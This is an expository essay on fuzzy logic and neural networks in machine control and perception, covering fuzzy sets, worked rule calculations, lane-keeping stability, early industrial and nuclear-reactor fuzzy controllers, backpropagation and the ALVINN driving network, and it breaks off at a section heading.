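# Fuzzy logic and neural networks in machine perception and control: the evidence on readable rules and predictable behaviour

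## Fuzzy rules, neural networks and four kinds of predictable behaviour

Fuzzy logic and neural networks are two ways for a machine to turn measurements into decisions. With fuzzy logic, an engineer writes rules in ordinary words, such as "if the pressure is high, close the valve a little", and a fixed procedure converts the words into numbers that control the valve. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers. Instead of writing rules, engineers run a training procedure that adjusts these numbers until the formula reproduces a collection of examples reasonably well. Both ideas took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, and engineers have since built both into vehicles, factories and household goods.

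A person can read the rules of a fuzzy system, at least when there are few of them, but nobody can read a large trained network in that way. Readable rules do not necessarily make a machine more predictable, and therefore safer where its errors can injure people, partly because "predictable" covers several properties that have little to do with one another.

### Finding the lane, then steering

A car that keeps itself in its lane first has to find the lane, a task called perception. A camera delivers a grid of brightness values, and a program turns that grid into a statement like "the car is 20 centimetres left of the centre and points one degree to the left". The car then has to calculate how far to turn its wheels, which is control.

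Perception and control can exist separately. Rajamani (2012), in *Lateral Vehicle Dynamics*, lists lane departure warning and lane keeping as separate kinds of automotive system. A warning system monitors the car's position in the lane and alerts the driver when the car is about to leave it, so it needs perception but leaves control to the driver. A lane-keeping system also has to steer.

Engineers call the physical thing being controlled the plant, and the device or program that commands it the controller. Here the plant is the car. *Vehicle steering* (Astrom and Murray, 2019) describes it with a simple "bicycle model", in which one front wheel and one rear wheel stand in for four. The model uses the car's forward speed and steering angle to calculate how its position and direction change.

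The controller and plant form a closed loop. IEEE's *Closed Loop Systems* contrasts this with an open-loop system, which applies a predetermined input without observing the result, such as a lawn sprinkler on a timer. In a closed loop, the controller compares the measured result with the desired one and uses the difference to correct its next command. The car steers, the camera picks up its new position, and the controller computes again, many times a second. Unlike a mislabelled holiday photograph, which doesn't affect how a program labels the next one, a bad steering command leaves a lane-keeping controller with a worse position to correct a moment later.

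### Degrees of membership

Fuzzy rules are based on fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced in *Fuzzy Sets* (1965). Zadeh observed that many everyday classes have no sharp edge. Dogs are animals and rocks are not, but starfish and bacteria have an ambiguous status. Things belong to a fuzzy set by degree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and the membership function is the curve that gives the degree for each possible value. For "numbers much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested a degree of 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such a description "precise, albeit subjective". This also applies to every membership function since, because somebody has to choose the curve, but the chosen curve gives an exact degree for each value.

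Saatchi (2024), in *Fuzzy Logic Concepts, Developments and Implementation*, gives an example with car speeds. Under sharp boundaries, 39.9 mph counts as "medium" and 41.1 mph as "high", although the two speeds hardly differ, and a controller with a separate rule for each would jump from one command to the other in between. With overlapping fuzzy sets, 37 mph is medium to degree 0.50 and high to degree 0.25, so a rule about medium speeds and a rule about high speeds can both apply, each in part. A common shape for the curve is a triangle that rises from a point a to a peak at b and falls to zero at c:

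degree of x = max( min( (x − a)/(b − a), 1, (c − x)/(c − b) ), 0 )

In the lane example, the set "slightly left of centre" might start at 0 centimetres, peak at 30 and end at 60. A car 20 centimetres to the left then belongs to it to degree 2/3.

These numbers are degrees of membership, not probabilities, although both run from 0 to 1. The driver at 37 mph can read the speed from the speedometer, and no further measurement will turn the 0.50 into a yes or a no, because there is no hidden fact about whether the speed is medium. Zadeh called the notion "completely nonstatistical in nature" and attributed the imprecision to missing criteria of membership, whereas probability theory deals with random variables. Zadeh added both remarks late. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1964), a laboratory report from the previous November, gives the same definition and sample values but does not mention probability.

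The arithmetic differs too. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every case must add up to one, whereas the two degrees at 37 mph add up to 0.75 and nothing has gone wrong. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, draw out a consequence. One can raise a single degree of membership and leave all the others alone, but raising one probability forces some other probability down. (Plenty of designers do draw their curves so that neighbouring degrees add up to one. That is a convenience, and it doesn't turn the degrees into chances.)

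Degrees of truth and probabilities also combine differently. Zadeh defined the degree of "A and B" as the smaller of the two degrees, and the degree of "not A" as one minus the degree of A. If a speed is low to degree 0.5 and a distance is large to degree 0.8, those two degrees are enough to determine that "low and large" holds to degree 0.5. Two events with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 could occur together with any probability from 0.3 to 0.5, depending on how they are connected. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021) give a weather example in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, where the chance of sun at noon and the chance of rain at midnight do not by themselves determine the chance of both. Zadeh's definitions also make 37 mph "medium and not medium" to degree 0.5, whereas the probability of an event and its opposite occurring together is always zero.

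Some have disputed the distinction between degrees of membership and probabilities. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013) reports Cheeseman's claim that the membership function for "young" is just the probability of "young" given a person's age. It argues that this notation presupposes an ordinary event, one that either happens or doesn't. If the value is still strictly between 0 and 1 when the age is known, then "young" is not an ordinary event, and the probability is a membership function under another name. The paper does allow one probabilistic reading, due to Hisdal, in which the degree is the proportion of people who would apply the word. That seems a perfectly good way to obtain a curve, for example by asking a hundred drivers whether 37 mph is "medium" and counting those who say yes, but it still measures how drivers use a word. A fuzzy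 system that puts "danger" at 0.1 has not estimated a one-in-ten chance of a crash, and anyone who reads it that way will misjudge the risk.

A fuzzy controller evaluates all its if-then rules in parallel, and their order doesn't matter (MathWorks, *Foundations of Fuzzy Logic*). It weights each rule by its firing strength, the degree to which the rule's conditions hold, and combines the rules' conclusions into one command. Mamdani and others worked out the full calculation in the 1970s, when they took control rules from human operators.

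### Units, weights and training

A neural network is made of small numerical units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds the products, and passes the sum s through a fixed curve. Saatchi uses the S-shaped sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−a(s − b))), which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1; a sets the curve's steepness, and b sets where it crosses one half.

A unit that applies weights of −1, 2 and −1 to the brightness of three neighbouring camera pixels can act as a crude stripe detector. A painted line on dark asphalt might give brightness values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, so the weighted sum is −0.1 + 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.6. On uniformly bright concrete, with all three values at 0.9, the sum is 0. If a is 4 and b is 0.8, the unit outputs 0.96 for the line and 0.04 for the concrete.

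Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the outputs of one layer can be the inputs of the next. Early layers might respond to stripes and edges and later ones to whole lane markings, although the division may not be this clear.

The weights in a real network start as random values and are set by training, not by hand. In training, the network is given an example that someone has labelled with the right answer, and the error is the desired output minus the actual one. If the stripe detector should have produced 1 but produced 0.3, the error is 0.7, and a simple learning rule raises each weight in proportion to that error and to the input it multiplies. After many thousands of these adjustments, the errors on the examples become small. With several layers, it is harder to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. Backpropagation, the procedure that made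 this practical, spread after 1986.

The three weights of the stripe detector are about as readable as any fuzzy rule, but larger networks are much harder to read. Connecting an image of 200 by 100 pixels to a first layer of 100 units already requires two million weights, and nobody chose any of them for a reason. Saatchi's remark that neural networks "can behave like a black box" refers to this problem. Anyone can inspect the weights, but doing so explains very little.

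### Four questions about predictability

Someone who calls a controller predictable may be answering any of these questions:

1. Can a person foretell the output by reading the system?
2. Does the closed loop stay stable, so that disturbances die away?
3. Does a stated limit hold for every input in a given range?
4. What happens on inputs unlike those that the designer or the training data covered?

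The steering half of the lane-keeping car is simple enough to show how much the answers can differ. Let y be the car's distance to the left of the lane's centre in metres, θ the angle at which it points to the left, and δ the steering angle to the left (all angles small and in radians). In a simplified bicycle model of a car with speed v and wheelbase L, y changes at the rate vθ, and θ at the rate (v/L)δ.

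Suppose the controller has one rule, which is to steer back towards the centre in proportion to the distance from it (δ = −k·y). The rule is easy to read, and anyone can work out the command for any position, so the controller passes the first question. But under this rule the car's sideways acceleration is −(v²k/L)·y, the same equation as for a weight on a frictionless spring, so the car swings from one side of the centre to the other and never settles. Delay makes the swings grow, because each correction is based on a position the car has already left. At 72 km/h, with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, k at 0.01 and a delay of 0.3 seconds between camera and wheels, the swings double in size about every three and a half seconds, so the controller fails the second question.

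The remedy is to add a rule that also steers against the heading: δ = −k·y − h·θ. With h at 0.1 and the same delay, the swings die away at 72 km/h, but they grow again above roughly 106 km/h. The rules are identical at both speeds, so reading them alone would not reveal the difference; stability depends on the controller, the car and the delay together. The numbers would differ for real cars, whose tyres slip and whose steering motors lag, but the difficulty would remain. Vörös and Takács, in *Stability Analysis of a Hierarchical Lane-keeping Controller with Feedback Delay*, analyse a controller that uses the same two measurements, sideways position and heading, and treat the delay of each separately.

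One possible limit is that the controller must never steer further left when the car is more than half a metre left of the centre. The one-rule controller always meets this limit because it always steers towards the centre, but it is unstable and swings the car off the road. The two-rule controller settles the car at ordinary speeds, but it sometimes breaks the limit. If the car is 0.6 metres to the left but points six degrees to the right, the heading rule outweighs the position rule and the controller turns the wheels slightly left. This is sensible, because it straightens the car before it shoots across the lane.

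Other limits are easy to guarantee. A final step can cap every steering command at two degrees, even if the command comes from a network with two million weights that no one can follow. But at 72 km/h, a steady two degrees still moves the car a metre sideways in about six-tenths of a second. When a limit depends on the situation, test drives can cover only some of the possible inputs, and engineers need a mathematical proof to cover the rest. Methods for producing such proofs for networks of useful size have mostly been developed since 2017.

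The question about unfamiliar inputs also concerns perception. At roadworks, temporary yellow lines often cross the old white ones. If the perception program follows the wrong pair, it gives the steering rules an ordinary-looking distance of 20 centimetres, and the rules then guide the car smoothly into a barrier. The rules are still readable and the loop is still stable, but the car is following a lane that isn't there. Similarly, a wet seam of tar that glints in low sun can produce the same three brightness values as paint, and the stripe detector will put out the same 0.96. Its curve returns a number between 0 and 1 for any input, and that number doesn't indicate whether the input is unfamiliar.

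Another kind of gap in fuzzy rules occurs when no rule applies to an input. Every firing strength is then zero, so there is nothing to blend and the output depends on a default supplied by the designer or the software. A reader who checks the rules one by one can easily miss this gap because no individual rule shows it.

Repeatability does not solve these problems, though it is sometimes offered as an answer. A fuzzy controller with a fixed rule base always gives the same output for the same input, and so does an ordinary neural network once its weights are fixed after training. But the one-rule controller is repeatable and still swings the car across the road, and the stripe detector will mistake the same glinting seam for paint every time. Repeatability also does not show what a slightly different input would produce, which matters because a camera on a moving car almost never delivers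 the same image twice.

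## 1965 to 1987: control rules taken from human operators

### From fuzzy sets to a steam engine

Zadeh's 1965 paper defined the fuzzy set but did not describe a controller. Gaines and Shaw (1985), in *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems*, trace the idea to a 1962 paper in which Zadeh, already a leading theorist of circuits and control, asked for a mathematics of "fuzzy or cloudy quantities". He thought the existing mathematics was inadequate for living systems, and increasingly for machines too. Zadeh took the step that mattered for control in 1973, in *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems and Decision Processes*. He let a variable take words such as "big" or "small" as its values, each defined by a fuzzy set, and gave a procedure for drawing a conclusion from an if-then rule whose condition is only partly true.

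Ebrahim Mamdani and his doctoral student Assilian, at Queen Mary College in London, wanted a machine that would learn to control a plant by itself. Their plant was the small laboratory steam engine that Mamdani (1974) describes in *Application of fuzzy algorithms for control of simple dynamic plant*. Gaines and Shaw recount that a controller starting from scratch learned nothing useful before the engine ran out of water. Mamdani and Assilian therefore gave it initial rules written in words, and used Zadeh's procedure to turn the words into numbers. *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, reprinted in 1999) reports that the rules alone worked "far better than expected". When the learning program started from those rules, it found only worse strategies, so Mamdani and Assilian turned their attention to the rules.

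The engine had two control loops. One adjusted the heat under the boiler to hold the steam pressure, and the other adjusted the throttle to hold the speed. Every ten seconds a computer took the error (how far the pressure or speed was from its target) and the change in that error since the last reading, and used the rules to turn these into a change in heat or throttle. P. J. King and Mamdani printed the full list of fifteen rules for the heat and nine for the throttle in *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning*, the London workshop proceedings edited by Mamdani and Gaines (1976). One rule, in paraphrase, is to raise the heat a lot if the pressure is far below target and is not already recovering quickly.

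For comparison, the researchers ran a conventional digital controller on the same engine. Gaines and Shaw identify it as a tuned PID controller, the standard industrial type, which adds together the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change, each multiplied by a fixed number called a gain. The engine responded differently at different pressures and speeds, and King and Mamdani report that no single set of gains gave good control everywhere. The fuzzy rules gave good control throughout and in many cases beat the PID controller. King and Mamdani attribute this to the rules being nonlinear. The rules could respond strongly when the pressure was far off and gently when it was close, whereas a PID controller with fixed gains always responds in proportion. If so, the rules may have worked better because they were nonlinear and not because they were fuzzy, as critics argued in the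 1990s.

### One control step, worked in full

Suppose the boiler pressure is 6 units too high and the error has grown by 2 units since the last reading. The designer's membership functions put an error of 6 in "zero" to degree 0.4 and in "high" to degree 0.6. They put a change of 2 in "steady" to degree 0.8 and in "rising" to degree 0.2. Four rules apply, and the firing strength of each is the smaller of its two degrees:

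| Pressure error | Change in error | Firing strength | Change in heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero (0.4) | steady (0.8) | 0.4 | 0 |
| zero (0.4) | rising (0.2) | 0.2 | −3 |
| high (0.6) | steady (0.8) | 0.6 | −5 |
| high (0.6) | rising (0.2) | 0.2 | −8 |

The simplest way to get one command out of this is to average the four conclusions, weighting each by its firing strength:

(0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−3) + 0.6 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−8)) / (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.2) = −5.2 / 1.4 = −3.71

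So the controller cuts the heat by 3.71 units, waits for the next reading and repeats the calculation. Each rule's conclusion is a fixed number, which makes this the simplest kind of Takagi-Sugeno controller, a design that came a decade after the steam engine controller.

In a Mamdani controller the conclusions are themselves fuzzy sets. "Cut the heat moderately" covers a range of cuts, with −5 as the most typical. The controller caps each conclusion at the firing strength of its rule and lays the capped curves over one another, keeping the highest at every point:

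degree of heat change y = max over all rules of min( firing strength of the rule, degree of y in the rule's conclusion )

The result is a lumpy curve over all possible heat changes, but the valve needs one number, which designers have picked in several ways. Suppose each of the four conclusions is a triangle that reaches two units to either side of its peak. King and Mamdani took the heat change with the highest degree, or the middle of the plateau if several tied, which here gives −5. The value that divides the area under the curve in half is −4.2. The curve's centre of gravity, a common later choice, is −3.67. Because the readings and rules are the same in each case, somebody who reads the rules can tell that the heat will go down, and roughly how far, but needs to know which method was used to predict the change more precisely.

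The command chosen by King and Mamdani's method can also jump. If the error falls a little, so that it is "zero" to degree 0.51 and "high" to degree 0.49, the highest part of the curve lies around 0 and the command jumps from −5 to 0, while the weighted average moves only from −3.71 to −3.32. Overlapping fuzzy sets are supposed to prevent such jumps, but they only do so if the last step blends the rules instead of using only the strongest one. Kickert and van Nauta Lemke, who used the same method on a warm-water plant, compared its behaviour to a mixture of ordinary control and "bang-bang" control, which switches between extremes. Their three fuzzy controllers all reached a new temperature faster than an optimised conventional one, but two tended to oscillate around it.

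King and Mamdani used the shape of the lumpy curve to judge the rule base. A single strong peak meant that one rule dominated, two peaks meant that strong rules contradicted each other, and a low, flat curve meant that no good rule covered the situation.

### The same rules on other plants

Encouraged by their results with the engine, King and Mamdani tried its pressure rules on a stirred tank of liquid, heated by steam and cooled through a heat exchanger. A change in heating took a minute to show in the temperature. In simulation, the temperature swung back and forth around its target, but the same rules worked well when they removed the delay. When they took readings once a minute instead of every thirty seconds, the swings eventually died out, both in simulation and on the real tank. The delay caused trouble, as it does in lane keeping, because the rules used only the error and its change,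 and so kept adding heat while earlier heat was still on its way.

At the workshop a participant named Hammond raised the lack of any stability theory for fuzzy controllers. Mamdani answered that stability proofs rest on a mathematical model of the plant, which is never exact, so that full confidence is never justified anyway. That much is true. He went on to claim that common-sense rules could not produce a runaway, and that oscillation was less serious and curable by tuning. Yet Carter and Hague of the British Steel Corporation, in the same proceedings, had pushed a simulated fuzzy controller to the edge of instability and got a runaway, though a more gradual one than with a conventional controller. (Engineers later found ways of proving stability for some fuzzy loops.)

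Carter and Hague's main subject was a plant trial, which produced the clearest industrial figures of the period. In a sinter plant, a drum mixes iron ore with coke and water before the mixture burns into lumps for the blast furnace. Air has to pass through the mixture, and too little or too much water reduces this permeability. On Teesside in September and October 1975, a fuzzy controller reduced the standard deviation of permeability by 40 per cent compared with manual control. The existing conventional controller typically achieved a reduction of 33 per cent, within a range of 20 to 40. On a later run the fuzzy controller achieved only 23 per cent. Halving the scale of its output raised this to 38 per cent, and doubling the scale made the control useless. The rules did not change between these runs. On these figures, the fuzzy controller performed about as well as the conventional one,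 and Hague told the workshop that it cost more.

Mamdani, Procyk and Baaklini also noticed that many of the early studies used the steam engine's rules with only minor changes. Their explanation was that in most plants the output goes up when the input goes up, so much the same rules will work. This somewhat weakens the idea that the controllers had captured an operator's special skill, since they may often have captured what any sensible person would do when reading a dial and adjusting a valve.

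Kiln control offers better evidence of real expertise. Gaines and Shaw quote a training manual that has lime-kiln operators increase the fuel when the burning zone is slightly too cold, but slow the kiln and reduce the fuel when it is drastically too cold. The fuel correction changes sign as the error grows. No controller with a fixed gain can imitate this, and an outsider would hardly guess it. Mamdani, Procyk and Baaklini pointed out that fuzzy logic could translate such rules directly. According to EPFL's short history of the field, the first industrial application was on a Danish cement kiln and began in 1975. That date looks early, since participants at the London workshop in January 1976 still spoke of cement kilns as a promising candidate.

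### Twenty rules for a sewage works

Until the end of the 1970s, fuzzy controllers had dealt only with plants of one or two inputs and outputs. Tong, Beck and Latten (1979), in *Fuzzy Control of the Activated Sludge Wastewater Treatment Process*, designed a controller for a harder case, a sewage works. In an activated-sludge works, micro-organisms in an aerated tank digest the sewage and then settle out as sludge, part of which flows back into the tank. Latten managed such a works near Norwich, and the three used his experience to write 20 rules that connected nine measurements to three settings: the oxygen level, the share of sludge returned and the amount thrown away.

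Tong and colleagues tested the rules for 600 simulated hours on a model of the works, using disturbances recorded at Norwich. Without the controller, pollution in the outflow rose far too high early and late in the run. With it, the outflow stayed well within the recommended limits except on three occasions between hours 400 and 475, when sludge spilled over the edge of the settling tank. They traced these spills partly to too much air in the aeration tank. They judged the controller a success but described models of such plants as little beyond the primitive stage, so the result is weak evidence of how the controller would perform at a real works.

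To look for faults, they plotted the firing strength of every rule over the whole run in what they called a rule activity chart. Two rules kept nudging the share of returned sludge while barely firing, and the paper suggested a threshold below which a rule should have no effect. Other traces, when compared, showed that the controller changed the sludge discharge about 20 hours after conditions called for it. One reason was that the rules tested whether the sludge concentration was low but not whether it was already recovering, so the controller kept correcting long after the need had passed.

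An experienced works manager had helped to write this short list of readable rules, yet it had a plain omission, which came to light when the loop ran. Once somebody had found the fault, the rules made it easy to say what was missing, and that may be the more reliable benefit of readable rules. Checking the list for completeness by reading it would have been hopeless, because nine measurements with only three words for each give 19,683 combinations of conditions, which the list covers with 20 rules.

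### The Sendai subway

In July 1987 the Japanese city of Sendai opened a subway line on which a fuzzy controller drove the trains. Seiji Yasunobu and Shoji Miyamoto of Hitachi had designed the controller. Unlike the steam-engine controller, it predicted at each step what would happen under several possible power or brake settings, then used fuzzy rules to rate each prediction on criteria such as comfort, running time and stopping in the right place. The designers used the operators' knowledge to describe a good stop and a conventional model of the train to make the predictions.

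The Sendai railway became the showpiece of fuzzy control. *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems*, a survey from 1990, lists automatic train operation among recent applications, along with cranes, lifts, car transmissions and nuclear reactors. Popular accounts praise the smooth ride and the energy saved, but the saving means little unless the controller used for comparison ran the same trains to the same timetable and was tuned as carefully. Comfort and economy also have little bearing on safety. On an automatic line of this kind, a separate protection system enforces the speed limits whatever the driving program commands.

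### The MIT research reactor

The most careful comparison took place on a research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a thermal power of 5 megawatts, where engineers began to control the power by computer in the early 1980s. Neutrons split atoms in the fuel, and each split releases more neutrons, some of which the control rods absorb. When an operator withdraws a rod slightly, each generation of neutrons is a little larger than the last and the power rises. Reactivity, written ρ, measures this growth and is zero when the power is steady.

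Ruan (1997), in *Fuzzy Logic in Nuclear Engineering*, gives the standard equations, where n is the neutron density, which follows the power:

dn/dt = ((ρ − β)/Λ)·n + Σ λᵢ·cᵢ

dcᵢ/dt = (βᵢ/Λ)·n − λᵢ·cᵢ

Λ is the time between generations, a small fraction of a second. A few neutrons, the fraction β, come out late, from fragments that decay over seconds or minutes. These fragments fall into six groups, with amounts cᵢ, shares βᵢ and decay rates λᵢ. The late neutrons make a reactor controllable, because while ρ stays well below β the power can grow only about as fast as they arrive. Control is still awkward because ρ multiplies n, so the same rod movement has a larger effect at high power than at low power. The power also keeps climbing after the rod stops, as long as ρ is positive, so a controller that waits until the power reaches its target before pushing the rod back in will overshoot.

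*Design and Experimental Evaluation of a "Fuzzy" System* (Bernard, Ray and colleagues, 1985) compared two rule-based controllers on this reactor. They had the same structure, but only one used fuzzy logic. The fuzzy controller performed better under degraded conditions, was less sensitive to noise and moved the rod mechanism less. In further tests it brought the power to new levels smoothly and without overshoot, and it coped with deliberate disturbances.

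Most comparisons of the time changed the rules, the nonlinearity and the tuning effort all at once. The MIT engineers kept the structure fixed, so they came much closer to testing the fuzzy part alone. The fuzzy version was less sensitive to noise and moved the rod less, which means less wear. The reason is probably the same as with car speeds. A noisy power reading that flickers across a sharp boundary sends the rod back and forth, whereas overlapping sets with a blended output soften each change.

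The fuzzy controller was compared only with the same rule base without the fuzzy logic, so the comparison does not show that a fuzzy controller works better than a good controller of another kind. An engineer could also have smoothed the non-fuzzy version by ordinary interpolation between the rules.

In their summary of the comparison, Bernard and colleagues mention no way in which the fuzzy version did worse. *Use of a rule-based system for process control* (Bernard, 1988) compares the rule-based approach with the analytic one, in which a designer derives the controller from equations of the plant. Bernard, who invented the rule-based approach, judged such systems "generally more robust", meaning that they keep working when conditions depart from what the designer assumed. But he recommended them as backups to analytic controllers, not as replacements. When Bernard and Lanning (1992) returned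 to the design of research-reactor controllers, they argued for building a model of the reactor into the control law, and reported that one such method tracked a planned power curve excellently. Rule-based controllers therefore seem to have been more robust but less exact than analytic ones.

Bernard also recommended using rule-based systems to give operators the reasons for the automatic controller's actions. A reactor operator who sees a rod move in can use a line such as "power slightly high and rising, so insert slightly" to judge whether the controller is responding to the reactor's actual state or to a faulty sensor. This is a sensible use of readable rules, and it does not require the rules to control the reactor. It was a proposal, however, and an experiment would be needed to test whether such explanations help operators catch more errors.

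### The limits around the MIT controllers

The fuzzy rules were backed up by a safety system that would act if the reactor's power went wrong. A controller was supposed never to trigger it. Bernard and Lanning (1986), in *Issues in the Closed-Loop Digital Control of Reactor Power*, report that the reactor's licence had recently been amended to permit the general use of closed-loop digital control. They considered this significant because whether the safety system was triggered now depended on the controller's design.

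The group's answer was a rule of a different sort, the reactivity constraint, which Bernard, Lanning and Ray (1985) describe in *Use of Reactivity Constraints for the Automatic Control of Reactor Power*. The controller may add reactivity only so long as it could still level the power off at the target by reversing the rod. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Engineers measure the speed of a power rise by the reactor period T, the power divided by its rate of change; a steady reactor has an infinite period. If the power is at 50 per cent of its limit, the target is 80 and T is 100 seconds, the power will arrive in

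100 × ln(80/50) ≈ 47 seconds.

The controller has 17 seconds to spare if the rod needs 30 seconds to remove the surplus reactivity, but it is already too late if the rod needs 60 seconds. The constraint exists to keep the reactor out of that second situation.

Such a constraint needs a model of the reactor and a few measurements, but like a cap on steering commands, it works with any kind of controller. The MIT group developed it alongside rule-based control in a programme that began in the late 1970s. According to MIT's *Controller System to Aid Diagnostics*, the programme also covered checking sensor signals and fault-tolerant operation. It is uncertain whether the constraint was active during the fuzzy runs. The group's digital experiments also left a margin below the reactor's licensed maximum power. *Digital control of power transients in a nuclear reactor* describes computer-controlled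 power changes between 20 and 80 per cent of that maximum.

### Later trials in Japan and Belgium

Fugen was a Japanese heavy-water power station that generated 165 megawatts of electricity. Its fuzzy controller regulated the feed water to keep the level in the steam drum steady, while other systems controlled the chain reaction. Ruan reports that operators controlled the level more effectively with it than with a conventional proportional-integral controller, which is a PID controller without the rate term.

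BR1 at Mol, Belgium's oldest reactor, got a fuzzy controller in a project that ran from 1995 to 1999. The reactor has a nominal power of 4 megawatts and usually runs at 0.7 megawatts. One control rod makes fine adjustments, and eight others move together for coarse ones. The classical controller moved the two kinds separately, while the fuzzy controller could coordinate them. Its rules covered the 35 combinations of seven grades of power error and five positions of the fine rod, and they are easy to follow. If the power is far too low and the fine rod has room to move, the controller withdraws it by a large step and does not move the coarse rods. If the fine rod is already fully out, the controller withdraws the coarse rods instead.

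The engineers moved slowly, although the rules were this simple. They first compared the fuzzy controller with the classical one, then built it into industrial control hardware, as *Controlling the power output of a nuclear reactor with fuzzy logic* (1998) describes. In 1997 Ruan still thought closed-loop tests were necessary to check the rule base in detail, and he expected licensing to be harder than the engineering. His team had built a transparent model with water tanks to try out control methods, because experiments on a real reactor took a long time to arrange. *Initial Experiments on Fuzzy Control for Nuclear Reactor Operations* reports on the later closed-loop tests. Ruan and Benítez-Read subsequently assessed the applications at MIT, Fugen, BR1 and a research reactor in Mexico together.

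The engineers at Mol could read all 35 combinations but did not take them as proof that the control loop would work as intended. Their caution was justified, because sensible rules had not guaranteed good control of the stirred tank or the sewage works.

### Few inputs, slow plants and separate protection

Most of these controllers used two measurements per loop. With seven words to describe each measurement, there are 49 combinations, so the controller's whole behaviour fits in a one-page table. A person can predict the output by reading it. This is due as much to the small size of the problem as to the method, since a table of 49 plain numbers would be nearly as easy to follow.

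The evidence on stability is experimental and, for its time, good. Several teams found that fuzzy controllers tolerated changes in the plant better than conventional controllers with fixed settings. But the plants they chose were slow enough for a person to watch and take over. The steam engine's controller acted every ten seconds and the sewage controller every four hours. Smith, a workshop participant, said that stability worried him less than it did the control engineers, because a human would stay in the loop in the systems he worked on, such as air traffic control. M'Pherson, another participant, said that fuzzy control was out of the question for fast and accurate defence systems, and Mamdani agreed. A slow plant does not guarantee stability. In the stirred tank, for example, the temperature changed over minutes, but so did the delay.

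The trials provide almost no evidence on whether fuzzy rules can keep a machine within safe limits, because nobody relied on them to do so. At MIT the reactor's safety system backed up the controller, and in Sendai the train protection system did. These backups were good engineering, but because of them even decades of safe operation would be little evidence about the rules themselves.

The MIT tests under degraded conditions provide the closest evidence on unfamiliar inputs, and they favoured the fuzzy controller. But the inputs in those tests were still instrument readings of known quantities. A pressure gauge can drift or fail, but reading it does not require telling a painted line from a seam of tar, as steering from camera images does. The designers could also ask an operator what to do about high pressure and get a usable reply, although Mamdani, Procyk and Baaklini warned that people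 do not always find it easy to put their decisions into words. A driver can likewise explain what to do when the car is too far to the left, but not how to find the lane from 20,000 brightness values.

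## 1986 to 1996: networks trained to see and steer

Training suits a skill that people have but cannot explain, because it needs only the camera images and a record of what the driver did. Engineers had trained single units in this way since about 1960, but few people knew a practical way to train several layers until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the account of backpropagation that made it popular. (Others had found the method earlier.)

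### One step of backpropagation

Take a toy network with two inputs, the brightness of the left and right halves of a road image. They feed two units, A and B, which engineers call hidden because they lie between the inputs and the output. A and B feed one output unit, where 1 means "steer left" and 0 means "steer right". Each unit passes its weighted sum s through the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In this image a bright road fills the left half, so the inputs are 1 and 0. With some arbitrary starting weights, the forward pass gives:

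| Unit | Weights | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 (left half), −0.2 (right half) | 0.4 | 0.599 |
| B | −0.4 (left half), 0.6 (right half) | −0.4 | 0.401 |
| Output | 0.5 (from A), −0.5 (from B) | 0.099 | 0.525 |

The driver steered left, so the output should have been 1, and the error is 0.475. Backpropagation multiplies this error by the slope of the sigmoid at that point, which is 0.525 × (1 − 0.525) = 0.249, to get a correction signal of 0.119. Each weight into the output unit then changes by the correction signal times the input it carried. The weight from A rises by 0.119 × 0.599 = 0.071, to 0.571, and the weight from B rises by 0.048, to −0.452.

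A and B have no target outputs, so their errors can't be measured directly. Backpropagation calculates a signal for each by multiplying the output's signal by the old connecting weight and the slope of that unit's sigmoid. For A, this gives 0.119 × 0.5 × 0.240 = 0.014. B gets −0.014 because its connecting weight is negative. A's weight on the left half therefore rises to 0.414, and B's falls to −0.414. The weights on the right half don't change because that input was 0. With the new weights, the same image gives an output of 0.541 instead of 0.525, slightly closer to the target of 1.

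In general, with t for the desired output, o for the actual one, f′ for the slope of the curve and η for a step size (1 in the example):

output unit: δ = (t − o) · f′(s)

hidden unit j: δⱼ = f′(sⱼ) · Σₖ δₖ · wⱼₖ

change in a weight = η · δ · (the number that came through it)

The sum runs over all the units k that unit j feeds. One backward pass corrects every weight and takes roughly as much computing as the forward pass, so the method remains practical with thousands of weights.

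### ALVINN

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a first version that used a camera and a laser range finder and learned from simulated roads. Other research groups already had road-following programs, and Pomerleau attributed part of their difficulty to processing that stayed the same whatever the road looked like.

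*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau's doctoral thesis (1992), describes the mature design, a small network with just under 4,000 weights. A program shrinks each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels. These 960 values feed four hidden units, which feed 30 output units that stand for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau tried up to 70 hidden units, but the larger networks took longer to train and didn't drive noticeably better. A network with no hidden units could steer reasonably well on a single-lane road, but it did worse on motorways, where it had to pick out thin painted lines.

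Each pixel's value came from a formula for its blueness, p = B/255 + B/(R + G + B), where R, G and B are the red, green and blue readings. Paved road is bluer than grass or dirt, and the formula also largely cancels the effect of shadows. The formula was written by hand, although the system was meant to avoid hand-written image processing. To justify it, Pomerleau trained a network on the raw colours. The network learned a similar weighting by itself, positive for blue and negative for red and green, but took six times as long to train.

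The network is trained to produce a hill of activity across its output units, centred on the correct steering direction. A unit d places from the centre should produce e^(−d²/10), so the units nearest the centre are also strongly active. Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that this makes learning easier, because two slightly different views of the road then need only slightly different outputs. If exactly one unit had to switch on, a tiny shift of the road would require a completely different output. Overlapping fuzzy sets smooth a controller's commands in much the same way. The program takes the centre of the hill as the steering direction, and a conventional PID controller turns the wheel.

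### Learning from a driver who stays on the road

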